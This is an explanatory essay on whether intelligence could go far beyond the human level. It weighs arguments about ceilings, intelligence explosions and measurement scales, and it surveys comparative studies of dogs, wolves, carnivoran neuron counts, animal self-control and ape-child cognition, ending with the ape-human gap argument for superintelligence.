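# Whether intelligence can go far beyond the human level: the evidence from animals, brains and machines

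## What it would mean for intelligence to stop just above the human level

Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, designing drugs, planning a campaign and persuading a committee. Machines already beat every human at particular tasks, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and people who study the question disagree about whether anyone could. Some hold the ceiling claim, that no possible mind could be much more intelligent than the most intelligent humans. If they are right, even the best future AI will be something like a very good scientist who can work without rest. Others think that humans are near the bottom of the range of possible intelligence. They often have in mind the species scale, which places intelligence on a single line from mouse through chimpanzee and human to possible machines.

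In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This rough definition is enough to start with, although some researchers, such as François Chollet, would rather measure how efficiently a system learns than what it can already do.

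The dispute is about as old as the field. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Irving John Good (1962), a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. He allowed that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that retrieve information superbly but write music and poetry that gifted humans would find uninspired. That ceiling would lie below the level of gifted humans, and he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Good (1965) made the classic case against a ceiling in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, arguing that a machine that far surpasses every human intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in an essay against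 what he called the myth of a superhuman AI, objected that intelligence has many dimensions, that none of them is infinite, and that thinking is only one ingredient of progress. By August 2026 the argument had moved to whether the explosion was already under way. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* contrasts Sam Altman of OpenAI, who believes that it is, with Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who answer that humans and machines are not progressing along a single scale.

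### Four different claims

People who say that intelligence stops near the human level may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who say that intelligence stops just above the human level may mean that brains cannot get much better. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good considered two sorts of explanation for why people are not more intelligent. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a firm or a country can grow too large. Or the limits might be physical. Perhaps neurons cannot be smaller without noise spoiling their signals, heads cannot be larger without making people top-heavy, and bodies cannot be taller because of their bones. Good preferred the physical explanations. The difference matters because trouble with organisation would also affect an artificial brain, while a limit on the size of the human head would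 not.

A much stronger claim, the ceiling claim proper, is that no physical system can do much better than humans. Kelly supports it with an analogy. Temperature, space and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too, and he asks why humans should not already be at the maximum. Speed does have a limit, but it is some thirty million times the pace of a sprinter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, complains that people constantly confuse the existence of an upper bound with being near it, and it is easy to do so when answering Kelly's question. Chollet makes a better argument in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. This at least includes a reason why the limit might be close, namely that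 humans already learn almost as well as anything can, though whether they do is an empirical question.

Another view is that a better mind is possible but would gain little by being better. Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells do. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, October 2026) makes a similar case using the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while plants for making uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. But these figures measure spending, not how much difference the physicists' thinking made. Robert Oppenheimer, whom the columnist also quotes, testified that without scientists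 there would have been no bomb. The columnist does concede a lot to machines, accepting that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Someone can believe that machines will surpass every mathematician and still expect cancer research to go slowly.

Finally, some people think that a better mind would be faster than ours but could understand nothing that we cannot. They argue from universality, the ability to carry out any computation or grasp any explanation, given enough time and memory. If humans have this ability, an artificial genius could only reach the same understanding sooner. Kelly might have welcomed this argument, but he rejects it because no real computer or brain has unlimited time and memory, and systems that are equivalent in theory are no longer equivalent when time matters.

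Whether this last view sets a ceiling at all also depends on whether time counts. A mind might do in an afternoon what would take a person a thousand years, by steps that a patient person could follow one at a time. It would be a superintelligence by the definition above, because nearly every task that matters has a deadline. Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a system with only the union of existing human abilities would outclass everybody if it ran faster, more cheaply and in many copies. So a person can accept universality for humans and still expect machines to beat people in every contest.

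### Which ceilings have any reason to be near us

Almost everyone agrees that intelligence has a limit. The philosopher Toby Ord studies the mathematics of Good's feedback loop, in which AI systems build their successors, and expects the growth to level off eventually. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop it, but he does not say how high any of them is relative to people. The last column of the table below is therefore an inference from what sets each ceiling.

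| Ceiling | What sets it | Any reason for it to lie near the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict a chaotic system | On some tasks, where people already come close to the best possible answer |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The matter and energy within reach, which for a very long time means one star | None |
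| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip, perhaps far short of what physics allows | None |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network, perhaps far short of the best use of the same computing power | None known |
| Training data | Whatever the available records leave out, such as skills that nobody can put into words | Yes, since people produced most of the records |
| Earlier stalls | Limitations of the AI that starts the process | Some, since the process starts when AI can do the work of human researchers |

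The limits that resources, chips and algorithms place on intelligence could fall anywhere, and one of them might even fall below the human level. But the physics of silicon doesn't depend on the human brain, so it would be a coincidence if the best possible chip supported a mind slightly better than Einstein's.

A system that learns by predicting what people wrote has human performance as its target, so it would not be surprising if its progress slowed near that level. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training by trial and error on problems where a program can check the answer. In fields with such problems, the human record no longer limits performance. Ord thinks that performance may plateau in fields without an automatic check, even with unlimited computing power. A stop near the human level is therefore fairly plausible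 for political judgement, for example, but hard to believe for mathematical proofs.

Machines could also end up close to the human level if Good's loop stalls early. The loop starts when AI can do AI research about as well as people can, so if it stalls soon afterwards, AI will stay at roughly that level. Such a stall would be evidence about the AI that started the loop, but a different starting design might get further. So neither a data limit nor a stall gives much support to a claim about all possible minds.

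Ord's simplest model of levelling off shows what a nearby ceiling ought to look like from below. Let A be an AI's capability, k the rate at which it would grow if nothing were in the way, and K the height of the ceiling. Then

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K).

When ability A is 1% of the ceiling K, its relative growth rate is 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling. At half of K, the rate is halved. If the ceiling is 10% above the best humans, a machine that has just matched them is at 1/1.1, or 91%, of K, and its relative growth rate has fallen to 9% of the rate without a ceiling. In this model, a ceiling just above the human level would therefore slow machines severely before they reached us, while a distant one would have no noticeable effect yet. Looking for this slowdown would be a good test for a nearby ceiling, but nobody knows how to measure A.

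### How far is "just above"?

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds from least to most intelligent, the ranking would give only their order, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. Ord regards this as a separate problem from defining intelligence, and one that fewer people have noticed. In his view, it is unclear what numbers to attach to the ranking, and whether progress looks like a straight line or an explosion depends on those numbers. Chess programs, for instance, have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

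The same point applies to reliability, where the arithmetic is easier. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some kind of question goes from failing once in 100 questions to once in 1,000, so it goes ten times as long between errors. A further improvement to 99.99% would multiply that interval by ten again. The first step adds only 0.9 percentage points and the second only 0.09, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. But the interval between errors, which engineers call the mean time between failures, grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

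Which scale matters depends on the use. Someone who asks single questions and can check the answers will barely notice the improvement. It matters much more in a job of 100 steps that must all be right. If errors are independent and the system cannot go back to correct them, a system that is 99% accurate per step finishes 37% of such jobs, while one that is 99.9% accurate finishes 90%. With 1,000 steps, the better system finishes 37% of jobs and the worse one about one in 23,000. So even if no machine ever beats people by more than one point on some test, a machine could still do work that no person can do.

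Enthusiasts can also mislead themselves with units. The evaluation organisation METR tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human professional would need. Ord observes that this number could in principle go to infinity and would only mean that a system was perfectly reliable on routine computer work of the kind METR tests. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, points out a related assumption in Altman's claim that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. The quoted phrase has a meaning only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something.

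We can define "just above the human level" without a universal unit of intelligence by using the gap that exists on most tasks between a competent professional and the best person alive. Intelligence stops just above the human level if, on nearly every task, no possible system could beat the best person by more than about that gap. This definition is still rough, because the gap itself needs a measure, and errors per thousand will not always agree with hours of work saved. But anyone who makes the claim in this form has to name a task and a measure, which lets others check it.

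### If intelligence is not one quantity

Riemer and Peter, and Kelly before them, raise a more basic objection than the one about units: there may be no single thing to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version. To score general intelligence, they say, you would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on every type and combine the results. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about equally plausible, and no fact would settle which model had the right weights. Treating the human mix of abilities as the standard does not help, because it is only one mix. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Present AI has a different mix, superhuman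 at some tasks and very weak at others, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence". They would drop the familiar progression from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

If intelligence has no single scale, it is meaningless to talk of a machine with an IQ of 10,000, but it is also meaningless to say that humans are near the top. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, yet a few pages later he asks why humans can't be at the maximum, which also assumes a single scale. He also places the human mind in a corner of an enormous space of possible minds. It would be surprising if that corner held the maximum of every dimension at once, and Kelly himself lists dimensions on which machines are already ahead.

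Much of the question still makes sense without a single measure of intelligence, though. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better at all of them than Felten, so we can tell that they are better centre fielders without deciding how much each skill counts. A mind that is better on every component is better overall under any weighting, and if it is far better on nearly all of them, only a very lopsided weighting will reverse the result. Superintelligence as defined above is likewise a claim about a great many separate comparisons, and needs no overall score. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be lethal, agree that intelligence is not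 one number in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that complications and bottlenecks are no reason to expect AI to stop close to the human range.

It is still unclear how far performance on each kind of task can exceed that of the best people, and whether the tasks with a lot of room for improvement make up nearly all of cognitive work or only a small part of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. That is a forecast about the machines people are likely to build, and it could be correct even if a mind that beat us at everything were possible.

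### What a forecaster would change

If the ceiling claim is true, forecasters would have to change less than they might expect. Ord points out that many recent models of explosive progress do not involve rising intelligence. They start from AI that does research as well as a human and let it become more efficient, so that the same computers run more and more artificial researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion. A ceiling on intelligence would not prevent it, and a tenfold speed-up would be enough to deliver a decade of progress every year. Forecasts would still include mass automation and the danger that somebody uses a million tireless experts to build weapons or seize power.

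If intelligence stopped just above the human level, the predictions that depend on quality of thought would have to be dropped. Machines would have no ideas that a large team of excellent people could not also reach, given time, and no plans too deep for human experts with good tools to understand. Good's intelligence explosion would soon stop producing better minds, though it could still produce cheaper ones. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim that more intelligence gains little would lower their expectations for medicine but not for mathematics. If the limit applies only to brains, the forecast for machines does not change, but Good's fallback is ruled out. He thought that if machines did hit a ceiling, the main hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women.

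Whether intelligence stops just above the human level matters mostly for the more drastic policies. Mowshowitz, who firmly expects superintelligence, thinks safety testing, transparency rules, audits and much more alignment research are worth having even if AI only becomes about as capable as people across most work. An international halt to frontier AI development has serious drawbacks, and he thinks the case for it depends on believing that machines will go well past the human level.

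## How humans, apes and domestic animals compare in measured cognition

Comparative psychologists have tested dogs, chimpanzees, people and dozens of other species, and which species does best depends a good deal on the task. On some tasks, a child of two and a half does no better than a chimpanzee. These results do not fit neatly on the species scale, which puts dogs, chimpanzees and people at successive points on one line.

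### Dogs beside wolves, cats and pigs

The psychologists Lea and Osthaus asked whether dogs are cleverer than one should expect, as many recent publications seemed to imply (*In what sense are dogs special*, 2018). They based their expectations on the fact that dogs belong to the order Carnivora, descend from animals that hunt in groups, and are domesticated. They then gathered the tests that researchers had given to dogs and to comparable species, including other carnivorans (wolves, cats and hyenas), other group hunters (chimpanzees and dolphins) and other domestic animals (pigs, horses and pigeons).

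Lea and Osthaus found nothing unusual in how dogs learn simple associations. Dogs have an excellent sense of smell, but pigs may have a better one. Dogs are not especially good at solving problems with physical objects, and spotted hyenas seem to do better. In experiments, dogs have not come close to matching a pigeon's ability to find its way home. Dogs do best at reading people, and they follow a pointing finger more reliably than chimpanzees do, although bottlenose dolphins and a grey seal have done better still. Young wolves are better at copying an action than dogs of the same age and upbringing. Chimpanzees and dolphins will inspect a mark on their own bodies when they see it in a mirror, but Lea and Osthaus knew of no evidence that dogs do the same. In a University of Exeter statement (2018), the reviewers said that "in each and every case" some other suitable species did at least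 as well as dogs.

This doesn't mean that dogs and pigs are equally intelligent. Lea and Osthaus declined to rank species and left out abstract reasoning, number and the sense of time, which matter a lot in any comparison with people. Experimenters have also rarely given different species the same test in the same way, and have studied dogs far more than any other carnivoran. An ability seen in dogs but not in cats may simply not have been tested in cats.

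### What domestication does to brains and behaviour

Dogs have smaller brains than wolves, even after allowing for body size. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* (Garamszegi and Kolm, 2024) reports a reduction of more than 24%. At least part of the difference is inherited. *The Australian dingo* describes a study of 45 wolves, 22 dogs and 82 crosses between wolves and poodles. Wolf brains were 29.8% heavier than poodle brains, and the brains of first-generation crosses were between the two in weight. Sheep, pigs and cats also have smaller brains than their wild relatives.

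Dogs' brains seem to have shrunk late. A team led by Thomas Cucchi, of the natural history museum in Paris, used CT scans to measure the space inside ancient and modern skulls. According to Bluewin's *Dog brains shrank by half in the course of taming* (2026), the Ice Age forerunners of modern dogs had brains as large as those of wolves at the time, and one skull from Belgium had slightly more space inside. By about 5,000 years ago, dogs' brains were 46% smaller than wolves'. Dogs' smaller bodies explain part of that difference, but HuffPost Greece's *Νέα έρευνα* reports that a considerable difference remained after the team adjusted for body size. The sample included only 22 prehistoric skulls, compared with 59 from modern wolves and 104 from modern dogs, so the timing of the change is based on few animals.

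There are two common explanations for why domestic animals' brains shrank. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, a study of pigs, sets out the older one. People feed and protect their animals, so the benefits of a large brain no longer justify the energy it uses. The other is that people bred the tamest animals. *The Australasian dingo archetype* notes that tameness goes with smaller brains, and especially with smaller forebrain regions involved in the fight-or-flight response. If so, much of the lost tissue may have been involved more in fear than in problem-solving.

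It is hard to find a loss of ability that matches the smaller brains of domestic animals. Lea and Osthaus found no substantial differences in cognition between dogs and wolves, apart from some disputed details of how they use human cues. Domestication is also not the only thing that shrinks brains. Garamszegi and Kolm predicted the dog's brain size from its body weight and the canid family tree, with each of 11 ancient breeds in turn standing in for the early dog. For eight of the breeds, actual brain size fell within the predicted range. The clear outlier among canids was the common raccoon dog, a wild species that hibernates.

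The changes in behaviour are easier to see. Domestic animals tolerate people at close quarters and accept unusual foods. Hand-reared puppies pay attention to pointing earlier than hand-reared wolf cubs, although the cubs can catch up with training. Harvard FAS's *How a little nurture, a little nature shaped your dog’s brain* (2026) describes brain scans which suggest that both breeding and individual training have shaped how dogs communicate.

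Pets are an odd group to use in these comparisons. People bred dogs to live and work with them, and many of the tests measure how well a dog responds to a person. A wolf that ignores a pointing finger may just be less interested in the gesture. Owners are also biased judges. Scientific American describes a study in which 137 pet owners rated their own animals above the average pet on desirable traits, including intelligence.

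### Why weight, ratio and neuron counts disagree

Brain size is a crude measure, and counting neurons gives a different picture. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues count them by dissolving brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, evenly suspended in the liquid. They count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, then use a stain that marks neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) applied the method to eight carnivorans in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, and seven of these species appear below. The cortex is the folded outer part of the brain, which is especially important for perception, planning and flexible behaviour.

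| Animal | Body (kg) | Brain (g) | Brain as share of body | Neurons in cortex (millions) | Neurons in whole brain (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded mongoose | 1.5 | 14 | 0.95% | 116 | 0.5 |
| Cat | 4.5 | 35 | 0.77% | 250 | 1.2 |
| Raccoon | 6.2 | 34 | 0.55% | 438 | 2.1 |
| Dog | 19.7 | 86 | 0.44% | 528 | 2.3 |
| Striped hyena | 40 | 99 | 0.25% | 495 | 3.9 |
| Lion | 180 | 199 | 0.11% | 545 | 4.7 |
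| Brown bear | 350 | 315 | 0.09% | 251 | 9.6 |

Of the animals compared, the bear has the heaviest brain, and the mongoose has the heaviest brain relative to its body weight. The lion and the dog have the most cortical neurons, while the bear has about as many as the cat. The bear still has the most neurons in the whole brain, because about 97% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

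Brain weight is misleading because neurons vary in size. A milligram of cat cortex holds about 10,300 neurons and a milligram of bear cortex about 1,100, so the bear needs about nine times as much cortex to have the same number. The ratio of brain to body is misleading because bodies can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to thinking. According to *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, fur farmers probably bred mink for size, and the braincase did not keep up, so relative brain size fell. The feral descendants of escaped mink regained much of the lost relative brain size, but mostly because their bodies shrank while the braincase stayed about the same size.

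Jardim-Messeder and colleagues counted neurons in only one or two animals of each species. Their figure for dogs is the average of two dogs, and one of them, a golden retriever, had more cortical neurons than the lion. They suggest that domestication does not change the brain's neuronal make-up, but they had no wolf to compare with the dogs.

Primates pack more neurons into a given weight of cortex than other mammals do. Earlier counts by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues put the human cortex at about 16 billion neurons, and estimates for the chimpanzee are around 6 or 7 billion. A person has two or three times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, and about thirty times as many as a dog. By ratio, the chimpanzee is much closer to us than to the dog. Nobody knows whether doubling the neurons doubles intelligence, and the only way to find out is to compare the counts with behaviour.

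### Self-control in 36 species

The largest attempt to relate brains to behaviour across species is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) reports that they tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. An animal failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the side again instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall.

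In MacLean and colleagues' tests of self-control, absolute brain volume predicted a species' success better than any other factor they tried, and the size of its social groups predicted little. Great apes got top scores on the cylinder task. If brain volume did predict self-control across the animal kingdom, that would be some of the best evidence that species can be ranked on a scale of intelligence with a physical basis.

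Later experiments made the pattern less tidy. MacLean and colleagues had tested very few birds, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reported that these birds match apes on this kind of test with far smaller brains. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (2018) linked success on the cylinder task to the size of the apparatus, not the size of the brain. Neuron counts might explain the crows' scores, because their small brains are densely packed with neurons, but they explain little of the success of cats, which have 250 million cortical neurons. The more likely explanation is that the task is too easy, and it cannot measure how cats and chimpanzees differ if both get top marks.

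The cylinder task is also a doubtful measure of self-control in the usual sense. The animal only has to stop a movement that isn't working. Turning down a small reward now for a larger one later is much harder, and parrots are good at it. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) therefore examines whether parrots' poor results on the cylinder task are due to the birds or to the task itself.

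*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the A-not-B results and found that monkeys and apes were the only group that did better than chance. Prosimians (lemurs and their relatives), rodents and birds did not, although the sample included only one rodent species and three bird species. Many of the non-primates seemed to keep returning to the cup that had held the food first. Brain size predicted A-not-B scores among monkeys and apes but had no detectable relation to them among other mammals (p = 0.71). On the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues did find a relation outside the primates. So bigger brains go with better inhibition among monkeys and apes, but in other animals the relation depends on the task.

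### Apes and young children on the same tests

None of these studies includes people. To compare apes with humans, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) built a set of tests that both can take, described in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged about two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Ten tasks dealt with space, quantity and cause, and six with communication, learning from others and understanding what others see or intend. Each participant took three to five hours to finish, spread over several days.

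Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations of how humans differ from apes. If people simply have more general intelligence, children should do better than apes on both physical and social tasks. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, children of this age should do better mainly on the social tasks, because they have not yet had time to learn much from their culture about the physical world. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for some individual tasks.

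| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Judging a quantity after some is added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
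| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but children scored about twice as high on the social ones. This seems to count against the idea that people simply have more of every ability than apes. But the social gap depends heavily on the score for copying a demonstrated solution, which makes up a third of the social average and comes from only three trials per participant. Without it, the gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

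Guessing also makes the physical scores harder to compare, because it tends to narrow the differences between them. A participant who guessed would be right a third or half of the time on most of the physical tasks, but only a third of the social tasks could be guessed that easily. Being tested by humans might also have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies it made no significant difference whether the partner was a human or another ape, and that the apes were bolder in the test room than the children.

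A bigger difficulty is that the children were ahead on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's intentions are one kind. The children were also better at controlling their impulses, and in all three species the participants who were good at this tended to do better on the physical tasks.

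The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the tie on physical tasks was between toddlers and much more mature apes. It doesn't last, because within a few years the children will be counting, reading and using dozens of tools. The source of that later lead needs explaining.

### More capacity or more culture

One explanation is that most of the human advantage comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up as each generation learns from the last. After enough generations, the result is more than any one person could work out in a lifetime. Herrmann and colleagues hold a version of this view. They think humans evolved skills for learning from others that develop early in life and help them acquire nearly all their other abilities. An adult's mathematics would then owe more to thousands of years of other people's work than to any great superiority in the individual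 brain.

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that genetic changes increased the amount of information that the human brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time, and that this improved memory, learning, social reasoning and tool use together. They think the physical basis is a greater density of neurons in the cortex. They argue that this difference of degree can produce abilities that apes seem to lack altogether, such as grammar, because many tasks have a threshold. For example, seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires relating four things at once. An animal that can relate only three will fail every problem of this kind, even though its capacity is just one item short.

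The two accounts predict different things. If capacity matters most, apes should have some success with nearly every skill thought to be uniquely human, but should fail as the load on that capacity increases. They should also learn more slowly than children when nobody is teaching them. If special social skills matter most, the human advantage should appear first and most strongly in learning from others.

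Much of the evidence fits the capacity account. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children completed all three stages. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, but field researchers rarely see an animal use one tool to make another. Macaques need extra training to group symbols in a hierarchy, which people do unprompted. Cantlon and Piantadosi also point to human advantages in remembering objects and sequences and in how fast individuals learn alone, though later experiments on chimpanzee memory complicate the first claim. These advantages would not be expected if humans were specialised only for social skills. Crows also fit the capacity account, since their neurons are about as densely packed as monkeys' and they do about as well as monkeys on many tasks.

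Cantlon and Piantadosi have more trouble explaining the toddlers' results. If small children have not yet reached their full capacity, that would explain the tie on physical tasks, but it is not obvious why they would be so far ahead on social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi's best reply is that learning by watching is harder than learning alone, because the learner has to keep pace with someone else, so a small advantage in capacity would show there first. This is plausible, but they concede that researchers have rarely compared the two kinds of learning across species. The 2025 reanalysis of the A-not-B task is also a little awkward for a theory of smooth continuity, because it found a step separating monkeys and apes from other animals. But that step is well below the one between apes and humans, and the cylinder results do not show it.

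Culture alone can't explain the difference. Apes that get more direct teaching than a human child still do not reach the child's level, so the difference must lie partly in the learner. Dogs have lived in human households for thousands of years and, as Herrmann and colleagues note, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones. Yet dogs have not started to accumulate knowledge of their own. Attending closely to people is evidently not enough, though dogs also imitate less convincingly than chimpanzees and so lack part of what the cultural account requires.

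Some results fit both accounts. Chimpanzees that learned tokens for "same" and "different" could solve problems about relations between relations, which apes usually fail. Cantlon and Piantadosi think a symbol represents a complicated idea in less space, which frees capacity. But the chimpanzees got the tokens from people, so a product of human culture made them better at reasoning.

The most likely explanation is that a larger capacity to learn made cumulative culture possible, and that culture then produced most of the cognitive difference between modern adult humans and apes. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard their theory as compatible with cultural accounts that include an expansion of learning and memory. Researchers still disagree about how much a human brain could do without culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively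 human skills, but it would be unethical to test this.

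## Whether the gap between animals and humans implies room above humans

Many people who expect superintelligence argue from the difference between apes and humans. They reason that a fairly small change in the brain separates chimpanzees, which fish for termites with sticks, from humans, who have landed on the Moon. Another such change might then put a machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

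Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of this idea in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In daily life we deal only with other people, so we tend to imagine intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, the species scale, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He put the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts and differ at most in small genetic adjustments. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

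Popular versions replace the chimpanzee with a dog or a chicken, and the economist Robin Hanson has responded to one about goldfish. All of them show how one mind can fail to grasp what another is doing. But the chimpanzee is the most useful animal for the argument because its ancestors and ours separated only a few million years ago, so a limited amount of biological change must have produced the gap. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recalls that Yudkowsky used the chimpanzee comparison against François Chollet in 2017. The post's author finds it compelling because humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees.

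Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The biological difference between apes and humans is modest.
2. The difference in what they can do is vast.
3. Nothing shows that improvements to a mind start to bring smaller gains at the human level.
4. So a further improvement of similar size could have a similarly large effect.

The change that produced the human brain was modest in anatomy and in the time it took, but it may have been a large change in design. The human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. But Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), doubts that size explains most of the difference in intelligence. If enlarging the brain of Australopithecus, an apelike ancestor, had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. On this view,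 most of the improvement must lie in how the brain processes information, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Did the gains shrink on the way to humans?

Yudkowsky's argument that the returns from additional thinking did not shrink as humans evolved starts with the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, brains would then shrink, and the body would use the saved energy for something else, such as fighting disease. Brains grew instead, so for most of human evolution, additional thinking must have improved survival and reproduction enough to justify the energy it used.

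He also uses a standard result about how mutations spread. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% in a population of half a million, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 87,500 generations, or nearly two million years, so evolution could hardly have built the human brain out of improvements that small.

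Shrinking gains would also have given other species time to catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest, but only one species has complex language and advanced technology.

These arguments concern reproductive success, which is not the same as thinking well. A slightly cleverer ape might have won many more mates. Yudkowsky accepts this, and he accepts that selection for better brains probably grew stronger over time, so steady progress may have required increasing selection. He also allows that the gains may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. The record therefore gives fair support to the view that improvements kept bringing benefits up to the human level, but it contains nothing from above that level. Yudkowsky's argument about higher levels is that there is no known reason for progress to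 become much harder just after the point humans happen to have reached.

### Why humans may be close to the minimum for civilisation

A separate argument depends on timing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, we started one because we were the first species able to, and we are not especially well adapted to the role.

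*How intelligent are we*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, gives a rough timeline from ratlike brains to civilisation. Ratlike brains took about 50 million years and a lot of restructuring to become like a chimpanzee's, but only about 5 million more to become human. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, which is 0.24% of those 5 million years and too little time for brains to have improved much since. If less intelligent ancestors had been able to build a civilisation, they would have done so earlier. A species that asks how intelligent it is soon after starting a civilisation is therefore likely to be only just intelligent enough to start one. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the most that physics allows.

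We have only one case to go on, because we can't observe other planets or other versions of our own history. Culture is also a rival explanation for the timing. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks that early humans had roughly our potential to learn science and mathematics but no surrounding culture that could teach them. Our species is at least 100,000 years old, so people may have been intelligent enough for civilisation long before they had one, and the slow growth of knowledge may explain the delay.

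That delay is short on an evolutionary timescale, about 2% of the 5 million years. If human intelligence was still rising when farming began, it can't have risen far past the minimum. But it might already have levelled off, perhaps because larger heads made childbirth too dangerous. A species' intelligence can stay level for a long time while its culture develops, and in that case we can't tell from the date of the first farms how far above the minimum it is. The first-arrival argument therefore needs evidence that intelligence was still rising, and the large brains of Neanderthals make that less certain.

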